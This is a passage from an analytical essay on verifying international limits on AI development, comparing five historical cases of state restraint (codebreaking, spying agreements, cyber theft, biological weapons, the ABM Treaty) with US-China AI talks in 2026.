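Some commentators argue that the United States and China already have a crude form of verification, because each spies so heavily on the other. If neither can keep a large project secret, neither can count on surprise, and an agreement might need few formal inspections. Governments that have already lost many of their secrets might also have less to fear from inspectors. The naval treaties between the world wars give this idea some support, since the parties relied on espionage and press reports to check compliance. Vaynman and Volpe find eight technologies that states have limited without any cooperative monitoring.

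All eight were easy to tell apart from their civilian counterparts. To check a limit on AI training, a spy would have to continuously monitor which programs were running. Harack and colleagues doubt that hacking and other intelligence work can provide reliable, continuing access to every computation in a rival's data centres.

Even imperfect espionage can provide some reassurance. Suppose A is 60% confident that B is complying, and A's spies would discover a violation 60% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, A's confidence should rise to 79%. That is enough in the earlier trust dilemma where a state needs 67% confidence to hold back, but not in the one where being left behind would be a disaster and it needs 96%. If the spies would discover 95% of violations, finding nothing would raise A's confidence to 97%.

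Spying is also a poor way to manage the trade-off. Inspectors see what both sides have agreed they may see, whereas a spy takes whatever is within reach, including model weights and weaknesses unrelated to the agreement. B's security suffers the full damage, yet B cannot be sure that A has learned the reassuring facts. B also doesn't know how likely A is to catch it cheating, so it may take the risk even if it would probably be caught. Espionage is more useful as a check on declarations, much as Harack and colleagues propose, than as a replacement for them.

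If a spy discovers a violation, the government has to decide whether to reveal it. Releasing the evidence may show the other side how the spy got in and end the access needed to catch the next violation, but an accusation without evidence may convince nobody. Coe and Vaynman connect this to what the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call the disclosure dilemma. They add that states that learn one party is cheating may see less reason to comply themselves.

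Photographs are comparatively easy to use as evidence. In October 1962 the American ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, showed the United Nations Security Council aerial photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba, and the other members could see the launchers. In February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The main source was an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, whom the Council could not question and who later admitted that he had lied. Evidence of a banned training run would be more like Curveball's testimony than Stevenson's photographs. It might be a stolen log file, which a government could have forged and only a few specialists could interpret.

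An international body could receive such evidence in confidence and use it to decide where to send inspectors, without revealing the source. Coe and Vaynman also suggest that a neutral monitor could ease the wider trade-off by reporting only whether a state was complying. But both states would have to believe that the body was impartial and that the other's spies had not infiltrated it, and Iraq had good reason to doubt this about the United Nations inspectors.

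## When states have held back, and what followed

States have tried restraint both with and without a way to check on their rivals. This section compares five historical cases, three about spying and two about weapons, by what the state gave up, whether the other side could check, what the other side did, and what the state that held back lost.

### The American codebreaking bureau

In 1919 the State Department and the US Army set up a codebreaking bureau under Herbert Yardley, a former code clerk. It worked in New York behind a commercial front and later became known as the Black Chamber. Its greatest success came at the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, where the United States wanted to limit Japan to six tons of large warships for every ten American tons. Japan asked for seven. Yardley's staff decoded telegrams in which Tokyo authorized its delegates to accept six if necessary, so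 the American negotiators held out until Japan agreed.

Henry Stimson became secretary of state in March 1929. When he learned of the bureau that spring, he withdrew his department's funding, and the bureau closed at the end of October. In his 1948 memoirs, he explained the decision with the line "Gentlemen do not read each other's mail."

The United States gave up less than this story suggests. The Army had already decided to run its own codebreaking, and it moved Yardley's files to a new Signal Intelligence Service, which William Friedman led from 1930 with a handful of staff. The Navy also had codebreakers. Stimson had acted in secret, so other governments could not respond to his example. They learned the details in 1931, when Yardley, who was out of work, published a book about the bureau. British codebreakers went on reading American diplomatic telegrams throughout.

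The closure still weakened American codebreaking. At the next naval conference, in London in 1930, the American delegation apparently had no comparable access to Japan's instructions, and Friedman's recruits needed several years of training before they could provide it. In September 1940 they broke Japan's main diplomatic cipher machine. By then Stimson was secretary of war, and he relied on the results. Only one department had stopped spying while the rest of the state continued, so the case offers little evidence about the dangers of stopping altogether. It does suggest that officials who object to spying may drop their objections as war approaches.

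### A no-spying agreement between allies

In October 2013 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported that the NSA had targeted Chancellor Angela Merkel's mobile phone. German officials had been discussing a no-spying agreement with Washington since the summer, after the first Snowden leaks. In August Merkel's chief of staff, Ronald Pofalla, had announced that the Americans were offering one. Emails that German media published in 2015 suggest the Americans had promised nothing so definite.

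In January 2014 President Barack Obama said that the United States would not monitor the leaders of close allies unless it had a compelling national security reason. He did not extend this assurance to their ministers, officials or companies. When German Chancellor Angela Merkel visited Washington in May, he said that the United States had no blanket no-spying agreement with any country.

Germany could not check even this narrow promise, because doing so would have required the NSA to show it a list of targets. That July German investigators arrested an employee of the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, on suspicion of selling documents to the CIA, and the government asked the CIA's chief in Berlin to leave. In 2015 it emerged that the BND had itself spied on allied governments.

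The security dilemma explains little of this failure. Germany and the United States were military allies, and neither expected the other to attack. They spied because the information was useful. An agreement would have required Washington to give up more than Berlin could offer in return, since Germany already cooperated with American intelligence. Neither lost much when the talks failed. If allies could not agree to a general ban on spying on each other, rivals in AI are unlikely to, even if they become less afraid of each other.

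### Commercial hacking after 2015

The United States and China reached a narrower agreement on 25 September 2015, when Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer to give its companies an advantage. The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage, such as the recent theft of the records of more than 21 million people from the US government's personnel office. American officials said that their agencies did not steal secrets for companies, so China was making nearly all of the concession. In return, China avoided sanctions the United States had threatened.

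The best-known figures on what followed come from the American security company FireEye. Its report *Redline Drawn* (2016) covered 262 intrusions by 72 groups that FireEye believed were based in China. The company counted about 60 intrusions in February 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi reached their understanding, so their understanding cannot explain all of it.

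FireEye pointed to several other causes. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and bringing their hackers under tighter central control. His anti-corruption campaign made it riskier for officers to hack for private clients. In May 2014 American prosecutors had charged five Chinese officers with commercial hacking, which showed that the United States could identify individual culprits.

Better concealment may also explain part of the fall. If Chinese groups had carried out a steady 100 intrusions a month while FireEye's detection rate dropped from 60% to 10%, its count would have fallen from 60 to ten. Many analysts believe that work passed from easily detected army units to more skilful hackers connected with the Ministry of State Security. Concealment is less likely to account for the whole decline, because FireEye also responded to break-ins at companies that had discovered the damage themselves.

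Accusations of cheating began almost at once. In October 2015 CrowdStrike, another American security company, reported attempts to hack seven technology and drug companies, the first of them a day after the announcement. In 2018 the US trade representative and a senior NSA official both said that China was not keeping its promise. That December, American prosecutors charged two men with working alongside China's Ministry of State Security to hack more than 45 technology companies, although some of the hacking predated 2015.

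The understanding probably reduced commercial hacking for a year or two, in large part because of the threat of sanctions. Private companies also provided a rough form of verification. They usually found a theft too late to prevent it, but China wanted to go on trading with the United States, so even a late discovery could hurt it. By 2018 the two countries were in a trade war, and China had less to gain from complying.

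### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and keep only defensive research. The military destroyed its stocks over the next few years. Nixon did not make this conditional on Soviet restraint. His advisers considered biological weapons slow, unpredictable and of little use to a country with nuclear weapons. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had also argued that poorer states could learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass killing.

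In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain led other states in signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It did not provide for inspections. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Soviet leaders then secretly expanded their programme. From about 1973 they built up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that made medicines, alongside the army's own laboratories. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, left for the United States in 1992. In *Biohazard* (1999) he estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its peak, and he described work on anthrax, plague and smallpox. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas doubt some of Alibek's technical claims, but their history, *The Soviet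 Biological Weapons Program* (2012), confirms that the programme was enormous.

Alibek recalled that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon and assumed the American programme had continued in secret. American counterintelligence may have encouraged this belief. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and intelligence analyst, argued in 2000 that the FBI had used double agents to feed Soviet intelligence false evidence of continuing American work. If he is right, a deception meant to waste Soviet money also made genuine restraint harder to believe. Nobody has shown that it changed a Soviet decision, and the generals and scientists in charge had their own reasons to expand.

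Western governments were slow to find out that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists, including Matthew Meselson, found this plausible. The scale of the Soviet programme became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the violation in 1992, after it had gone on for about two decades.

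Yet the United States seems to have lost little. Soviet germs did not change the military balance, because the United States could still answer any large attack with nuclear weapons. In the trust formula, P − S, the extra harm from holding back alone rather than racing, was small. If that harm is only 0.1, and R is 1 higher than T, a government needs just 9% confidence that its rival will also hold back. Nixon could therefore be wrong about the Soviet Union without great harm, much as York thought Truman could have waited before building the hydrogen bomb. The loss might have proved much larger in a war, as the United States had few defences against some of the diseases that Soviet scientists were preparing.

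### Satellites protected by treaty

The same two governments did better with missiles. On 26 May 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, a limit they later cut to one. An interim agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years, leaving the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles and the United States with 1,054.

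A missile shield threatens a rival's ability to retaliate, even if it looks defensive, so the rival has reason to build more missiles to get through it. Each side removed one of the other's reasons to arm by giving up national shields.

Both agreements relied on national technical means for verification. Each country promised not to interfere with the other's means of checking, or to frustrate them through deliberate concealment. In practice this protected the reconnaissance satellites each used to spy on the other's missiles, though the agreements did not name them and the United States did not officially admit to having any until 1978. The agreements did not ban possessing weapons that could destroy satellites, and the Soviet Union resumed testing such weapons in 1976.

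The arrangement survived some alarms. In late 1975 bright infrared light from the Soviet Union dazzled American early-warning satellites, and some observers suspected a laser attack. The Pentagon concluded the light came from fires along gas pipelines. In 1983 an American satellite photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, because one deep inside the country could help guide a national missile defence. Soviet officials said the radar was for tracking objects in space. They admitted the violation in 1989 and later dismantled the radar, which had never operated.

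The ABM Treaty required the United States to give up little that it wanted to keep. Congress voted in 1975 to shut the only American missile-defence site, almost as soon as it was fully working. The treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002 to build defences against smaller nuclear powers.

The United States and the Soviet Union kept competing in areas that satellites could not monitor. A photograph could show a launcher but not how many warheads its missile carried, and the 1972 agreements did not limit warheads. The American Minuteman III carried three and the Soviet SS-18 up to ten, so both arsenals grew rapidly while the number of launchers hardly changed. Better algorithms could similarly undermine a limit on data centres by making AI more capable without adding data centres.

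### Calls and talks about AI in 2026

In 2026 the letter *Pacing the Frontier* and an essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower AI development. In the essay, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for others. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the call and promised to match that commitment. ETV Bharat reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Admitting evaluators does not commit a company to slowing down, though they could one day help to check an agreed pace.

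Trump and Xi, meanwhile, agreed in Beijing in May to hold a new round of talks on AI safety. Former American officials said in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) that such talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. China could hope to learn the same about the United States. Both governments can therefore use talks to gather intelligence openly, which gives them reason to attend but also to say little.

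The first meeting took place in September as part of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, at their Washington summit, Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, which was to meet by November. Chinese officials also welcomed the dialogue as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

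In a speech on 10 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for Washington, said he expected the US and China to compare methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

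Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not take major military action autonomously. The Chinese account was vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which reported Xi as saying that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech analysis, notes that China's foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* reports that Trump, asked what minimal safeguards would mean, replied that he and Xi had not discussed definitions.

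In November 2024 President Joe Biden and Xi had already made a narrower agreement that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The 2026 understanding would cover far more operations, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. From outside, an attack that an officer approved in two seconds looks the same as one that no officer approved. The promise might hold anyway, because generals have their own reasons not to let a machine start a war. But if one side came to believe that human approval was slowing its forces dangerously, it could drop the practice without the other knowing.

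It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. Around 21 November the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed a second AI dialogue for the 27th. On 24 November Abiri, writing in the Chinese outlet Caixin, was still discussing what the meeting should cover, and suggested requirements that developers must meet before releasing a system. By early December neither government appears to have announced that the dialogue had happened. The presidents did talk about AI in Shenzhen, but they had promised a working-level exchange.

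Other contacts went ahead. Officials from the two defence departments met in Washington early in November to discuss crisis communications, and a maritime safety group met in Shanghai from the 18th to the 20th, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The two militaries were also making slow progress on a memorandum on preventing accidents. Sky News Arabia reported that Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

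None of this slowed the competition. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips abroad, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* reports that on 1 December China's commerce ministry objected to these rules and to American sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets. The ministry called the allegations baseless.

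An allegation of spying also arose just before the summit. Nvidia's chief executive stepped down after confirming a relationship with a woman whom American security services suspected of being a Chinese agent. China called the accusation groundless, and Nvidia had said its board had no reason to believe secrets were compromised. Trump said he did not raise the matter with Xi. This fits bin Oslan and Johnson's account of governments that overlook suspected spying to protect a relationship they value, though Trump may have thought the allegation was unproven.

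### Where restraint held

The table compares the attempts. The last row covers only the Shenzhen understanding because the other talks of 2026 have not yet produced any limits.

| Attempt | What the state gave up | Could the other side check? | What followed | Cost of holding back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US codebreaking, 1929 | One bureau, while the Army and Navy continued | No | Other states went on reading American telegrams | A few years of diplomatic intelligence |
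| US–German talks, 2013–14 | Monitoring of allied leaders, with exceptions | No | Both countries kept spying on allies | Little |
| US–China cyber understanding, 2015 | Theft of trade secrets for companies | Partly, through security companies | Fewer detected intrusions, then new accusations | Little for the United States, more for China |
| US biological weapons, 1969 | The whole arsenal | No | The Soviet Union expanded its programme | Little, in the absence of war |
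| US–Soviet agreements, 1972 | National missile defences and extra launchers | Yes, by satellite | Both mostly complied, but added warheads | Little |
| Military AI, 2026 | Major military action without a human | No known method | Too early to tell | None visible |

The American ban on biological weapons survived Soviet cheating because the United States did not need the weapons. The limits on missile defence survived because each side would see a serious violation years before it mattered. American analysts found the Krasnoyarsk radar before it was working, with ample time to respond. A rule can therefore last if a state can tolerate cheating or would detect it early enough to act.

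The 2015 understanding met neither condition fully. American companies could not get their secrets back, and security companies usually noticed intrusions after they had happened. But commercial hacking consists of many thefts over many years, so the United States could punish one theft to discourage the next. This approach would not work for a single secret training run whose result decided the competition.

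Precise limits also seem to have helped. Germany asked for a general end to spying and got a promise about a few leaders. The United States and China named one kind of theft, and the missile agreements relied on counting launchers that both sides could see. The Shenzhen understanding is closer to the German case, because the two governments have not defined a major military action or said how much human involvement is enough.

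Political relations may explain some of these results better than the design of the agreements. The missile agreements came during détente, a period of easier relations between Washington and Moscow, and the fall in Chinese hacking ended as the trade war began. Yet the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme during the same détente, so good relations are not enough when neither side can check compliance.

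These five historical cases are a very small sample. Four yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a state could check the other side's compliance and whether it could withstand being cheated, make 16 combinations, and five cases can cover at most five of them. Several explanations will therefore fit the cases equally well. The United States is also a party to every case, mostly because its records are unusually open.

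The surviving record is also biased. Historians know about the Soviet germ programme in large part because insiders defected, and a better-hidden violation could make another agreement look like a success. Rival governments that all quietly chose not to start a programme may have left nothing to study. Neither government in any of the five cases believed that the first to cheat might become unbeatable, whereas some people in Washington now believe this about superintelligence.
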